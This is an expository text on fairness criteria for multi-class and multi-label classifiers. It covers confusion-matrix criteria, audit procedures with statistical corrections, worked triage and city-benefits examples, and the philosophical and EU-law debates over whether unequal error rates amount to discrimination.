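Equal diagonals require only that the classifier recognise each true label at the same rate in every group. Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, suggest this criterion for cases where every outcome is good. Their example is a university deciding whether an accepted student gets ordinary admission, a scholarship or a place in an honours programme.

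The diagonal doesn't show where the errors go, as *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) also points out. In an example from Grazioso and colleagues, a lender sorts applicants into "prime", "subprime" and "reject". Suppose it correctly classifies 60% of the subprime applicants in each of two groups, but upgrades the rest to "prime" in one group and rejects them in the other. The diagonal entries for "subprime" are equal even though the two groups are treated differently.

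Putzel and Lee's classwise version adds a second requirement, that each label's false positive rate be equal across groups. (The formula in their main text differs slightly, but their appendix uses this rate, and so do Rouzot and colleagues.) With K labels, Rouzot and colleagues count 2K constraints for the classwise version and K² for equalized odds, so 14 labels require 28 constraints instead of 196.

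The drawback is that errors can shift between cells. In this invented triage example, each group has 100 patients with each true label, and each cell shows how many were marked "routine", "urgent" and "emergency".

| True label | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80, 0, 20 | 80, 20, 0 |
| Urgent | 20, 80, 0 | 0, 80, 20 |
| Emergency | 0, 20, 80 | 20, 0, 80 |

In both groups, every label has a false negative rate of 20%, a false positive rate of 10% and a precision of 80%. Accuracy and the ratios of false negatives to false positives are also equal. But the tool sends a fifth of Q's emergencies to the routine queue and none of P's. Of the criteria in the two tables of definitions, only equalized odds and off-diagonal equality fail. Every label would pass one-versus-rest tests, because they merge the other two labels a patient could have.

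Putzel and Lee give a realistic case where such shifts matter: predicting whether a person will reoffend within one year, two years, three years, or never. Predicting three years for someone who reoffends after one is a worse mistake than predicting three for someone who reoffends after two. The classwise version counts both simply as false positives on "three years".

They present the classwise version as less restrictive than equalized odds, which is true only if the groups have the same mix of labels. A label's false positive rate depends on how common each of the other labels is in a group, as with "no finding" on chest X-rays. In groups X and Y above, the confusion matrices are identical, yet A's false positive rate is 41% in X (58 of 140) and 32% in Y (82 of 260). People in X who do not have A are more likely to have C, which the classifier often mistakes for A. A classifier can therefore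 satisfy equalized odds but not the classwise version, or the reverse, as in the triage example.

Rouzot and colleagues loosen the requirements further by applying them only to "sensitive labels", those with a great effect on people's lives. They argue that constraining every label is not always necessary and can make a classifier less accurate. The result then depends heavily on which labels are chosen. In groups X and Y, the classifier would pass a test with C as the only sensitive label, because C has a false negative rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 3.3% in both groups. It would fail a test of A, because A's false positive rate differs between the groups. Someone concerned about missed emergencies might well choose only "emergency", although the harmful mistake, labelling an emergency "routine", is also a false positive on "routine".

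### Tolerances and single scores

Grazioso and colleagues propose off-diagonal equality, which covers only the mistakes. They prove that a classifier that satisfies it exactly also satisfies equalized odds. Each row of the matrix adds up to 100%, so if all the error rates match across groups, the rates of correct answers must match too.

Real classifiers seldom have exactly equal error rates across groups, so auditors allow a tolerance, and a classifier can then meet one criterion and fail the other. Suppose the rate of each kind of error may differ by up to 2 percentage points between groups. With 14 labels, a case can be misclassified in 13 ways. If all 13 differences run in the same direction, the groups can differ by up to 26 points in how often the classifier recognises a true label, even though each difference is within the tolerance. Auditors can catch this gap by separately checking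 the diagonal of the confusion matrix, which shows how often each label is recognised correctly.

The formulas also differ in what they compare a group with. Grazioso and colleagues compare every group with every other. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each group's rate with the rate for the whole population and limits the difference to a chosen tolerance. The population rate is closest to that of the largest groups. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, two small groups on opposite sides of the population rate can differ from each other by 10.

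*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) calls the extension of equalized odds to many classes an open challenge, with no universally accepted definition of the loss. The requirement is fairly settled, since several of these papers give the same one, but how to combine many unequal confusion-matrix cells into one number remains open.

Grazioso and colleagues report the largest gap across all combinations of labels and groups. This follows a principle they take from the philosopher John Rawls, that a system is only as acceptable as its treatment of the worst-off group. However, the largest gap gives no information about the groups in between, and when there are many small groups, it can come from a handful of cases.

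*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* uses total variation, which adds up the differences between the groups across a row and halves the sum. For the emergencies in the triage example, the groups differ by 20 points on "routine" and 20 on "urgent", so the total variation is 20 points. That is the share of Q's emergencies that would need a different label for the two rows to match.

Sabato and colleagues instead estimate what share of the population the classifier treats differently from a common baseline. The baseline is an unobserved confusion matrix, so they look for the one that minimises this share. On their measure, a severe gap affecting a very small group counts for little, whereas a measure based on the largest gap would give it full weight. All of these measures equal zero for groups X and Y, because they summarise violations of equalized odds and these groups show none.

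### Conflicts with three or more labels

Adding labels does not remove the conflict between precision and error rates. Grazioso and colleagues require equal precision on every label, which is stricter than the usual test for two outcomes. COMPAS had nearly equal precision for Black and white defendants on its "higher risk" label, but its "low risk" label was correct for 65% of the Black defendants and 71% of the white defendants who received it.

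They also prove, more generally, that if base rates differ between groups, a classifier cannot satisfy both separation and sufficiency, provided that it sometimes gives one particular label to cases of every true label. Separation is their term for equalized odds. Sufficiency means that among people who receive a given label, the mix of true labels is the same in every group.

Two groups with different mixes of true outcomes must differ either in their error rates or in the proportions of true outcomes among people given the same label. In group X, the classifier gave label A to 57 people who truly had A, 18 who had B and 40 who had C. It gives A to 95% of true As, 30% of true Bs and 50% of true Cs. Dividing each count by the matching rate shows that X contains 60 true As, 60 true Bs and 80 true Cs. If group Y had the same rates and the same proportions of true outcomes among people labeled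 A, the same calculation would give it the same mix as X.

A second conflict, between demographic parity and equalized odds, can disappear when there are more than two labels. Demographic parity requires the classifier to give each label to the same share of every group, regardless of the true labels. With two labels and unequal base rates, a classifier can satisfy both criteria only if its predictions are unrelated to the true labels. Grazioso and colleagues prove that with three or more labels, a useful classifier can satisfy both if the differences between the groups happen to cancel out in its decisions, though they consider this exceedingly rare in practice.

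A classifier that satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds can still be unfair. For example, a classifier might label every A correctly and label everyone else B. One group of 100 people has 50 As, 10 Bs and 40 Cs, and another has 50 As, 40 Bs and 10 Cs. Demographic parity holds because 50 people in each group are labelled A and 50 are labelled B. Equalized odds holds because the classifier treats each true label the same way in both groups. Yet it misclassifies 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, and every mistake is a C labelled B. The classifier therefore fails even the crudest criterion, equal accuracy. It also fails predictive parity, because a B label is correct 20% of the time in the first group and 80% in the second.

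An advantage of demographic parity over the criteria based on error rates is that it does not rely on the recorded true labels. Those labels can be as biased for defendants as for patients, for example if police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct.

### Several labels at once

A multi-label classifier has a separate two-by-two table for each label, so the simplest approach is to apply the criteria for two outcomes to each table. This ignores which labels occur together. Suppose a classifier finds pneumonia in 90% of patients who have only pneumonia and in 50% of those who also have fluid around the lungs. If 20% of one group's pneumonia patients have both conditions, the classifier finds 82% of that group's pneumonia cases. If 60% of another group's pneumonia patients have both, it finds 66%. The 16-point gap exists only because the two conditions occur together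 more often in the second group.

Comparing only people with exactly the same set of labels would avoid this, but 14 labels allow 16,384 sets, and most would contain few people or none. In *SimFair*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found the same problem with only 152 possible sets. They predicted type of employer and occupation as well as income from a standard collection of 48,842 census records, and only 18 of the sets had more than 100 people in the test data.

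One solution is to include people with similar label sets but give them less weight than exact matches. The Jaccard score J measures similarity as the number of labels two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The weight is exp(γ(J − 1)), where γ controls how quickly the weight falls as the sets become less alike. For example, if an employer wants to compare how its screening software scores men and women who deserve offers for both job 1 and job 2, the comparison would also include people who deserve an offer for only one of those jobs, with less weight.

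| Offers the applicant deserves | Jaccard score | Weight if γ = 1 | Weight if γ = 5 | Weight if γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jobs 1, 2 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Job 1 only | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Job 3 only | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

SimFair requires the weighted average of the classifier's scores on each label to be the same in every group. When γ is close to zero, everyone counts almost equally and the criterion approaches demographic parity. When γ is very large, only people whose labels exactly match the chosen set count, and the criterion approaches equal opportunity for that set.

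Borrowing from similar cases makes the estimate more stable. In the census data, the ordinary estimate of the equal-opportunity gap for the most common label set was 0.17. When Liu and colleagues kept only 5% of the people with that set, the estimate rose to 0.27, although the classifier had not changed. The SimFair estimate with γ = 5 moved less, from 0.18 to 0.15. With γ = 10 it rose from 0.17 to 0.23, because at that setting it depended almost entirely on the few exact matches. Borrowing also introduces some bias, because people who deserve only one of the two offers may receive different treatment from people who deserve both.

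Liu and colleagues also treat equal average scores as enough for demographic parity and equal opportunity, but their classifier assigns a label only when its score reaches 0.5. If every woman scores 0.4 for a job, while half the men score 0.8 and the other half score 0, both groups average 0.4. The classifier would recommend half the men and none of the women.

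## How to test a multi-label system for uneven errors

Equal average scores can go with very unequal decisions, so an audit should start from the decisions people receive. It can follow seven steps.

1. Record what each label leads to and the threshold in use.
2. Mark each label as a benefit, a burden or a description, and decide which errors on it matter most.
3. Count the false positives and false negatives on every label in every group.
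4. Compare the direction of each difference as well as its size.
5. Count which false labels accompany which missed labels.
6. Put an interval around each difference, and allow for the number of comparisons.
7. Read the individual cases behind the largest differences.

The first two steps come before any results, because an auditor who has seen the results can pick the labels that look best. In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) describe a similar order at Facebook. They first list a decision's harms and benefits for each group, then explicitly choose how to weigh them, and only then measure whether the system matches that choice. The measurement can't show whether the choice was good.

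### A worked example

Suppose a city uses a classifier to sort applications for help, and an application can receive any combination of three labels. "Housing help" and "disability support" are benefits because they send the application to a team that provides the service. "Fraud check" is a burden because it delays the application for weeks. The effect of a descriptive label, such as "written in Urdu", would depend on what staff do with it. An auditor has 1,000 applications from each of two groups and knows which labels each application should have received.

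| Label | Effect | Missed in group P | Missed in group Q | Wrongly given in P | Wrongly given in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing help | Benefit | 60 of 600 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Disability support | Benefit | 20 of 100 (20%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Fraud check | Burden | 25 of 50 (50%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 19 of 950 (2%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |

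The false negative rates differ by 30 points on two labels, in opposite directions, but both differences disadvantage Q. Its disabled applicants lose support more often, and its dishonest applicants escape a check less often. Its honest applicants are also five times as likely to be wrongly checked.

The group that fares best can change from label to label. In the synthetic card-spending data used in *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models*, the differences between ethnic groups varied widely across the nine industries. An auditor therefore can't use one "privileged" group as the standard for every label.

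That paper also proposes weighting labels by importance, which makes sense if a missed disability claim matters more than a missed housing claim. But its formula multiplies the gap between two labels by the difference between their weights, so if the two labels matter equally, the result is zero however large the gap. Weighting each label's own gap between groups would be better.

Error rates also depend on how many easy cases the test contains. Bakalar and colleagues give the example of posts like "Happy birthday!", which no bullying filter would remove. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 200 of 1,000 borderline but harmless posts in each of two groups. If one group also wrote 1,000 birthday greetings and the other wrote 9,000, the groups' false positive rates are 10% and 2%, although the filter treated similar posts alike.

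An auditor can instead look at cases that score close to the threshold and see how many truly have the label. If a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, assigning the label whenever its probability exceeds 1/(1 + c) minimizes the expected harm. That cutoff is 20% if a miss is four times as bad. The auditor can also work backwards from the cases at the threshold. If 25% of them have the label in one group and 17% in another, the system in effect weights a miss three times as heavily as a false alarm in the first group and about five times as heavily in the second.

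This check can't replace comparing error rates, because they can differ even when the threshold is the same. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a doctor treats men and women for cancer at the same 20% threshold but misses 43% of men with cancer and 22% of women with cancer. The check also needs many cases near the threshold, which rare labels seldom have.

### What averages hide

A single figure for each group would hide most of what went wrong in the city's system. A micro-average pools the counts from all labels before dividing, which gives a false negative rate of 14% for P (105 of 750) and 16% for Q (120 of 750). These rates mostly reflect housing help, the common label, which accounts for 600 of the 750 true cases. A macro-average takes the mean of the labels' separate rates, so every label counts equally. It gives 27% for both groups, because Q's extra misses on disability support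 are offset by its fewer misses on fraud checks.

Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, describe the same risk in image tagging. A model could be equally good overall at pictures of men and pictures of women, yet perform poorly on neckties when no men are in the picture and on handbags when no women are. Averaging the sizes of the gaps, regardless of direction, prevents them from cancelling out. In the city's system, the average gap in false negative rates would be 20 points, but this figure wouldn't show who was worse off.

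Threshold-free scores such as AUC can fail to show a gap in error rates, as with the chest X-ray classifiers. For example, if the city's fraud scores follow bell curves of equal width, the error rates in the table correspond to an AUC of about 0.93 in both groups.

Error rates depend on the threshold, so an auditor who chooses a new threshold is testing a different system. Hall and colleagues chose new thresholds for each version of their test and found that some gaps in error rates grew, or gained or lost statistical significance, from one version to the next. They suggest the changing thresholds may explain this.

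### One label at a time

Each row of the city's table tests a single label. In a multi-class system, such one-versus-rest tests treat all the other labels as one, so the hypothetical triage tool could label one group's emergencies "routine" and another's "urgent" and still pass.

Grazioso and colleagues measured how much merging labels can matter. They sorted census records into three classes by income and education, then trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on those records. They calculated the equalized-odds gap between men and women in three ways: with a separate yes-or-no model for each label, with the three-label model but two of its labels merged for the test, and with that model's full confusion matrix.

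| Label | Separate yes-or-no model | Three-label model, label tested alone | Three-label model, full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, low education | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Low income, high education | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| High income | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

For the first label, the gap was 7 points in the separate model and 33 points in the full table. But testing the second label alone would also have shown a 33-point gap, so testing each of the three labels would have been enough. The experiment is good evidence against using one label to represent the rest, but weaker evidence against one-versus-rest testing itself. The 7-point figure also comes from a different model; within the three-label model, the comparison is between 9 points and 33.

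Their second dataset better illustrates what testing one label at a time can miss. It records whether students dropped out, were still enrolled or had graduated, and the researchers compared four groups defined by gender and international status. In the three-label model, no label tested alone showed a gap above 0.45, but the gap in the full table was 0.61. However, only about 110 of the 4,424 students were international. The researchers averaged their results over ten test sets, each with about 11 of these students, so one or two people could have produced a very large gap.

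One-versus-rest tests can also exaggerate a gap. In the census data, accuracy on "high income" alone differed between the sexes by 12 points, but accuracy across all three labels differed by only 4. The classifier must have confused the two low-income labels less often for the sex with more high-income mistakes. The high-income test doesn't count those confusions because it merges the two labels.

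A multi-label system has no full confusion matrix, so for each missed label, the auditor has to count the false labels on the same applications. In group Q, 50 applicants missed out on disability support. Suppose 30 of them also received an undeserved fraud check. If the two errors were unrelated, we would expect about 5 (10% of 50). The classifier may therefore be treating something common in disabled people's applications, such as an irregular work history, as a sign of fraud. The error rates in the table would be the same whether 5 or 30 applicants had both errors.

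With 14 labels, each group has 14 × 13 = 182 possible pairs of one missed label and one false label. An application with two missed labels and one false label counts towards two pairs, so the pair counts can add up to more than the number of applications. Counting the misses that come with no false label is also useful, because a person who gets no service needs a different remedy from one who gets the wrong service.

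An auditor can reasonably merge labels that have the same effect on people. Sabato and colleagues give the example of vote prediction, where an auditor might treat two similar parties as equivalent. They prove that merging labels can lower their measure of unfairness but never raise it. Merging labels with different effects can therefore make a system look fairer than it is.

### How much could be chance

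Rare labels leave few true cases to test. If 20 people in a group have a label and the classifier misses 6 of them, the false negative rate is 30%. The standard error is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7/20, or about 10 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 20 points, giving a range of 10% to 50%. For the difference between two such groups, the margin is about 28 points. Reducing the margin for one group to 5 points would take about 320 true cases. If 1% of the group has the label, the auditor would have to test about 32,000 people to find that many.

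This formula fails when the sample contains no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. A classifier with a true false negative rate of 14% would still miss none of 20 positive cases about one time in twenty. A Wilson or exact binomial interval avoids this problem.

In the city's system, the gap in missed disability support is 30 points with a margin of about 13, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A gap of 15 points with a margin of 28 could mean no disparity or a severe one, and reporting it only as "not significant" would hide that uncertainty.

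Hall and colleagues calculated their intervals with a bootstrap, which works for almost any measure. They randomly resampled the test images 250 times, allowing repeats, recalculated the gap each time and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. If a test set has several images of each person, the auditor should resample people instead of images, or the interval will usually be too narrow.

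Testing many labels and groups also produces false alarms. With 14 labels, six groups and two kinds of error, an auditor who compares each group with everyone else runs 168 tests. Even if the true error rates were the same in every group, about eight of these tests would show a significant difference at the 5% level. With the nine labels and 24 groups in the card-spending data, the auditor would run 432 tests and get about 22 false alarms.

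The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 168 tests, a gap must then exceed about 3.6 standard errors instead of 2. This prevents nearly all false alarms, but it can easily miss real gaps in small groups, which are often the groups the audit is meant to protect. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits only the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it flags. An auditor can also choose in advance a few errors that would do the most harm, correct only for those tests, and treat any other gaps as leads to check on new data.

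Measures that report only the worst cell are especially vulnerable to chance. If six groups each have 20 true cases of each of 14 labels, and the classifier's underlying false negative rate is 30% for every group and label, the largest gap between any two groups on any label will still typically be about 40 percentage points. To find out what chance alone would produce, the auditor can randomly shuffle group membership among the people who truly have each label, recalculate the largest gap, and repeat this a thousand times.

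### Choices that change the result

Choices that seem technical can change the size of a disparity, and even which group seems worse off. Hall and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on two collections of everyday photographs. They compared images whose annotations mention men with images whose annotations mention women, and scored each label by average precision, another measure that doesn't depend on a threshold.

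Like precision, this score depends on how common the label is. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of earrings and has a false positive rate of 5% for both women and men. If earrings appear in 30% of the women's pictures and 3% of the men's, precision is 87% for women and 33% for men. If both groups instead have one picture with earrings for every five without, precision is 76% for both.

The researchers repeated their test with this one-to-five ratio for every label. On "umbrella", "dress" and "hair", the model had seemed to do better on images of women, but these gaps shrank or disappeared. On "earring" and "helmet", the gap reversed. On average across all labels, the original test had shown no significant difference between the groups, but the new one showed that the model did better on images of men.

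Hall and colleagues recommend either fixing the ratio or comparing true and false positive rates, which don't depend on it. This is good advice for photo collections, where the ratio often reflects how someone assembled the data. It is less suitable when the test data represent the people a hospital or court sees, because a gap in precision is then real and fixing the ratio would hide it.

When an auditor tests a model on somebody else's data, the model's labels may not match the dataset's. "Parking lots" in one list might correspond to "garage" or "parking meter" in the other. Hall and colleagues tested a classifier on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from around the world, and matched Dollar Street's labels first to a list of about 22,000 classes and then to a list of 1,000. The choice of list changed the size of disparities, with a larger disparity for Africa under the shorter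 list, but the researchers don't report that it reversed any.

The researchers also looked at the images behind the largest remaining gaps, and often found that a label meant different things in different groups. About 30% of the "shower" pictures from Asia showed a bucket or basin, compared with under 5% of those from Europe. "Base" was more often a baseball base in images of men and the bottom of an object in images of women. The groups were also unreliable, because annotators had labelled pairs of animals "mother" and "child". When they stopped using those words to identify women and men, the gap for "bear" shrank.

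### When groups or correct labels are unknown

Auditors often don't know which group each person belongs to. Bakalar and colleagues say that internet platforms rarely collect or infer users' race, religion or sexual orientation, and that privacy concerns sometimes left their team without the data for an analysis. In the card-spending data, ethnicity was unknown for about 30% of customers and came from an outside company's model for the rest. Leaving out people whose group is unknown could bias the audit, which is a good reason to calculate their error rates separately.

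Guessing which group each person belongs to tends to shrink the measured gap in error rates. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of true cases in one group and 50% in another, equally large group. If the guess is wrong for a random 20% of each group, the measured rates will be 26% and 44%, a gap of 18 points instead of 30. If the guesses are wrong more often for people the classifier misjudges, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

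Sabato and colleagues developed a way to audit a classifier without data on individuals. It requires only each group's size, the share of its members who truly have the label, and the share the classifier assigns it to.

| Region | Truly have the label | Receive the label |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 30% | 50% |
| Right | 70% | 70% |

The lowest possible overall error for this classifier is 10%. To achieve it, the classifier would have to give the label to everyone on the left who should have it and to another 20% of the region who shouldn't, and make no mistakes on the right. Its false positive rate would be 29% on the left and zero on the right. If both regions have the same error rates, the totals allow only a false positive rate of 35% and a false negative rate of 15%, which give an overall error of 25%. So if the developer reports an overall error of 15%, the auditor can conclude that the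 error rates differ between the regions without examining individual cases.

Sabato and colleagues' method gives a minimum for their baseline measure of unfairness, but the true value can be much higher. They tested it on more than 800 classifiers built from census records, with US states as the groups. The minimum was typically 48% of the true value for linear models and 23% for decision trees. With only two groups, the minimum can be almost useless. In a comparison of men and women on another census dataset, it was 0.5% when the true value was 5.1%.

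In a multi-label system, the auditor can apply this method to each label separately. In a multi-class system with three or more labels, the calculation no longer guarantees a minimum level of unfairness. A high result is only a hint of unfairness, and if the result is low, the auditor can't prove anything worse from the totals.

The correct labels may be as uncertain as the groups, as the dispute over chest X-rays showed. When human reviewers supply the labels, Bakalar and colleagues have an expert re-label a sample, then audit the reviewers much as they would a classifier. They assume that a reviewer weighs the evidence in each post and calls it bullying when the evidence passes a personal threshold. They estimate how strict that threshold is for each group from the reviewer's two error rates and the share of posts that are truly bullying. The estimate will be wrong if the expert shares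 the reviewers' bias, or if the evidence doesn't follow the bell curves the method assumes, for example because many posts are obvious and a separate cluster is ambiguous.

The expert's sample must include cases that did not receive the label, since misses occur only among those cases. When the label is rare, the sample must be large. In the city's system, 932 applications from group Q lack the "disability support" label, and 50 of them should have it. A random sample of 100 of these applications would contain about five misses. A sample of 100 applications without the label from group P would contain about two, and that difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

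## When unequal errors count as discrimination

An audit may find that a city's software misses half the disability claims in one group and a fifth in another, but that doesn't settle whether the gap is unfair or illegal. Philosophers disagree about whether fairness requires equal error rates, and EU and US law allow some disparities that an organisation can justify.

### The case for equal error rates

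Two patients with pneumonia have the same claim to a correct diagnosis, whatever their race or sex. If a classifier misses 10% of the pneumonia cases among men and 40% among women, it seems to treat sick women unfairly. This intuition is the main argument for equalized odds.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends a weaker claim that starts from the difference between believing something and acting on it. She describes a mother who found a live bat in the house where her baby slept. The paediatrician thought it unlikely that the bat had bitten the baby or had rabies, but still recommended rabies shots because the disease is fatal without prompt treatment. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. We can use precision to judge how far to believe a label, but to decide how to act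 on it, we also have to weigh the two kinds of error.

Hellman argues that we can express a rule for acting either as how confident someone must be before acting or as the balance of errors we accept. The jurist William Blackstone did the latter when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If juries needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but only a probability above 50% to convict Black defendants, everyone would recognise this as discrimination. Hellman thinks that applying Blackstone's ratio only to white defendants would be the same wrong expressed as a balance of errors.

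She therefore compares groups by the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, as if a false positive mattered less when the defendant was Black.

But Hellman concedes that this appearance can mislead. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a fair court would free nearly all of them, and the ratio of its errors would be far from Blackstone's. The balance of errors depends on both the rule and the strength of the evidence against the people in each group. She concludes that an unequal ratio is not itself unfair but is a reason to suspect unfairness.

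One reason is that the data may be wrong, for example because arrests reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. Another is that an accurate prediction can compound an earlier injustice. If prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them may be right about the risk, but it makes them suffer again for a wrong that someone else did to them.

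Hellman also explains why the direction of errors matters more than their number. Suppose an exam measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's. If the errors mostly give men higher marks than they deserve, men as a group have little to complain about. Well-prepared men lose the chance to stand out, but so do well-prepared women, because no one reading the marks can tell who earned them.

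The legal scholar Aziz Huq wants to compare a tool's harms and benefits for a whole racial group, including people the tool doesn't score. Much violent crime takes place within racial groups, so a tool that wrongly flags some Black defendants may also protect Black victims. Hellman replies that the comparison should be between the Black and white people the tool scores. Her answer is persuasive for defendants, because protecting a neighbour does not compensate someone wrongly jailed. It fits hate-speech filters less well, because a missed attack harms people whose texts the filter never scored.

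### The case against equal error rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates do not measure unfairness. He describes two sections of a class with false positive rates of 10% and 40%, although the risk of error is 20% in both. The following invented numbers show how this can happen when a teacher marks essays "pass" or "fail" and 20% of each kind of mark is wrong.

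| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good essays marked "fail" | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Poor essays marked "pass" | 18 of 50 (36%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |
| "Fail" marks that are wrong | 8 of 40 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| "Pass" marks that are wrong | 18 of 90 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |

If the teacher looks for the same signs of quality in every essay, a student who switched sections would get the same mark. Long concludes that students have no reason to prefer the section with the lower false positive rate. The rates differ because the sections contain different mixes of essays.

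Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe the same ambiguity in general terms. Error rates alone don't show why a group has a higher false positive rate. The classifier may apply a lower threshold to that group, which they consider discrimination, or the group may have a higher base rate.

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) goes further with an example in which the base rates are equal. Each of 40 people receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes to one of two rooms. A program reads the label and predicts "heads" if the chance is above 50%. It ignores which room the person is in, and no other method could predict more accurately.

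| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads | 75% for 12 people, 12.5% for 8 | 60% for 10 people, 40% for 10 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate of "heads" | 30% (3 of 10) | 40% (4 of 10) |
| False negative rate of "heads" | 10% (1 of 10) | 40% (4 of 10) |
| Precision of "heads" | 75% (9 of 12) | 60% (6 of 10) |
| All errors | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The program makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to fair and so harder to predict. Nobody gets a worse prediction because of the room they are in, yet the program violates equalized odds, predictive parity and equal accuracy. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, it satisfies only calibration. Calibration requires that in every group, 60% of the people with a score of 60% turn out to have the label, and likewise for every other score.

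Hedden's example proves that a fair classifier can have unequal error rates, but he accepts that unequal rates may still be evidence of unfairness. He also distinguishes predictions from how they are used, so a fair prediction can contribute to an unfair decision.

### How far the coin example applies to people

Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the program needs information only about the coin itself to predict how it will land, while a classifier judges a person using data about other people. They argue that the two kinds of prediction differ morally, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people. Hertweck (2023), a co-author, explains that they accept Hedden's argument but doubt its relevance to machine learning. Their reply leaves open whether fairness to people requires equal error rates.

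Hedden also gives a version of the example with ordinary predictions about people. A perfectly calibrated program predicts who will default on a loan, and the borrowers are assigned to two rooms at random. The program's error rates may differ between the rooms, but it does not treat anyone worse because of their room.

The example of borrowers assigned to rooms at random works best when the rooms are small. With 20 borrowers in each room, chance can easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points in error rates, but with 20,000 in each, the rates would be almost identical. A large gap between large social groups therefore needs an explanation that involves the groups. Hellman wants people to investigate because the explanation may be innocent, such as a difference in age, or it may be poor records or past discrimination.

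The coin example also assumes that nobody could make a better prediction, which is rarely true of diagnosis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes predicting a future event from reporting a present fact. When the hospital takes the X-ray, the patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, and a sharper image or more training examples might reveal which.

Lazar and Stone's proposal, as summarised in the encyclopedia, takes this into account. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening predictions for advantaged groups. The coin program passes because nobody could improve it. An X-ray classifier fails if it misses more disease in a disadvantaged group only because its developers collected too few examples from that group. This is a better test than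 equal error rates alone, although people will disagree about what is unreasonable.

Calibration has problems too. The encyclopedia reports Hu's argument that only a perfectly accurate classifier can be calibrated for every possible group. A score that means the same for men and women may mean something different for older and younger women. Calibration also depends on the recorded labels, so a classifier that copies doctors' oversights can look calibrated.

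### When no group is tied to the missed label

These arguments compare groups on a single label. Suppose instead that a triage tool misses 60% of patients with condition C and 5% of those with condition A, and that each condition is equally common and equally hard to detect in every social group. Patients with C fare worse than patients with A, but no social group fares worse than another.

A patient with C may still legitimately complain that the hospital should have used a better tool. This complaint does not depend on how well the tool serves anyone else, so it is non-comparative in the encyclopedia's terms. Hellman doubts that people have a general right to the most accurate test available, but a hospital that knows its tool misses most cases of a dangerous condition can be negligent without discriminating.

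*Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter from a textbook on fair machine learning, uses "discrimination" only for treatment that systematically disadvantages a social group. An employer who rejects left-handed applicants for no good reason acts arbitrarily but does not discriminate in this sense, because left-handed people do not face similar barriers throughout society. If they did, handedness would deserve the same concern as race or gender. By this standard, the extra misses on C are not discrimination.

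The answer can change if C is more common in one social group, as it was in group X. Groups X and Y had identical confusion matrices, so equalized odds held, but people in X suffered far more of the misses. Under Lazar and Stone's proposal, the tool is unfair if X is a disadvantaged group and the developers could reduce those misses without unreasonable sacrifice.

The label may also define a protected group. Even in group P, where the city's classifier performs better on disability claims than it does elsewhere, it misses 20% of them, compared with 10% of housing claims. The extra misses affect disabled people, so the difference between the labels is already a reason to investigate possible discrimination against them.

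The textbook chapter describes six accounts of why discrimination is wrong. Applied to the city's system, they would object to different things.

| What makes discrimination wrong | When it would apply to the city's system |
|---|---|
| Using irrelevant characteristics | The classifier treats an irregular work history as a sign of fraud when it isn't one |
| Generalising too coarsely | Irregular work histories do predict fraud, but medical records would identify the honest applicants |
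| Prejudice | Staff tolerate the misses because they think less of disabled people |
| Disrespect | Undeserved fraud checks imply that disabled people are dishonest |
| Penalising what people can't control | Applicants lose support because of a lifelong condition |
| Compounding injustice | The training data contain few valid disability claims because the city used to reject them unfairly |

Any of these faults could produce the same error rates, and so could a label that is hard to recognise. An auditor therefore has to find out what caused the misses before judging whether, and why, they are wrongful.

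### Direct and indirect discrimination in EU law

EU law recognises two main forms of discrimination, which Grazioso and colleagues set out with the relevant directives. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. The law permits this only under express exceptions. An example is software designed to require stronger evidence of illness from one ethnic group before assigning the label "urgent".

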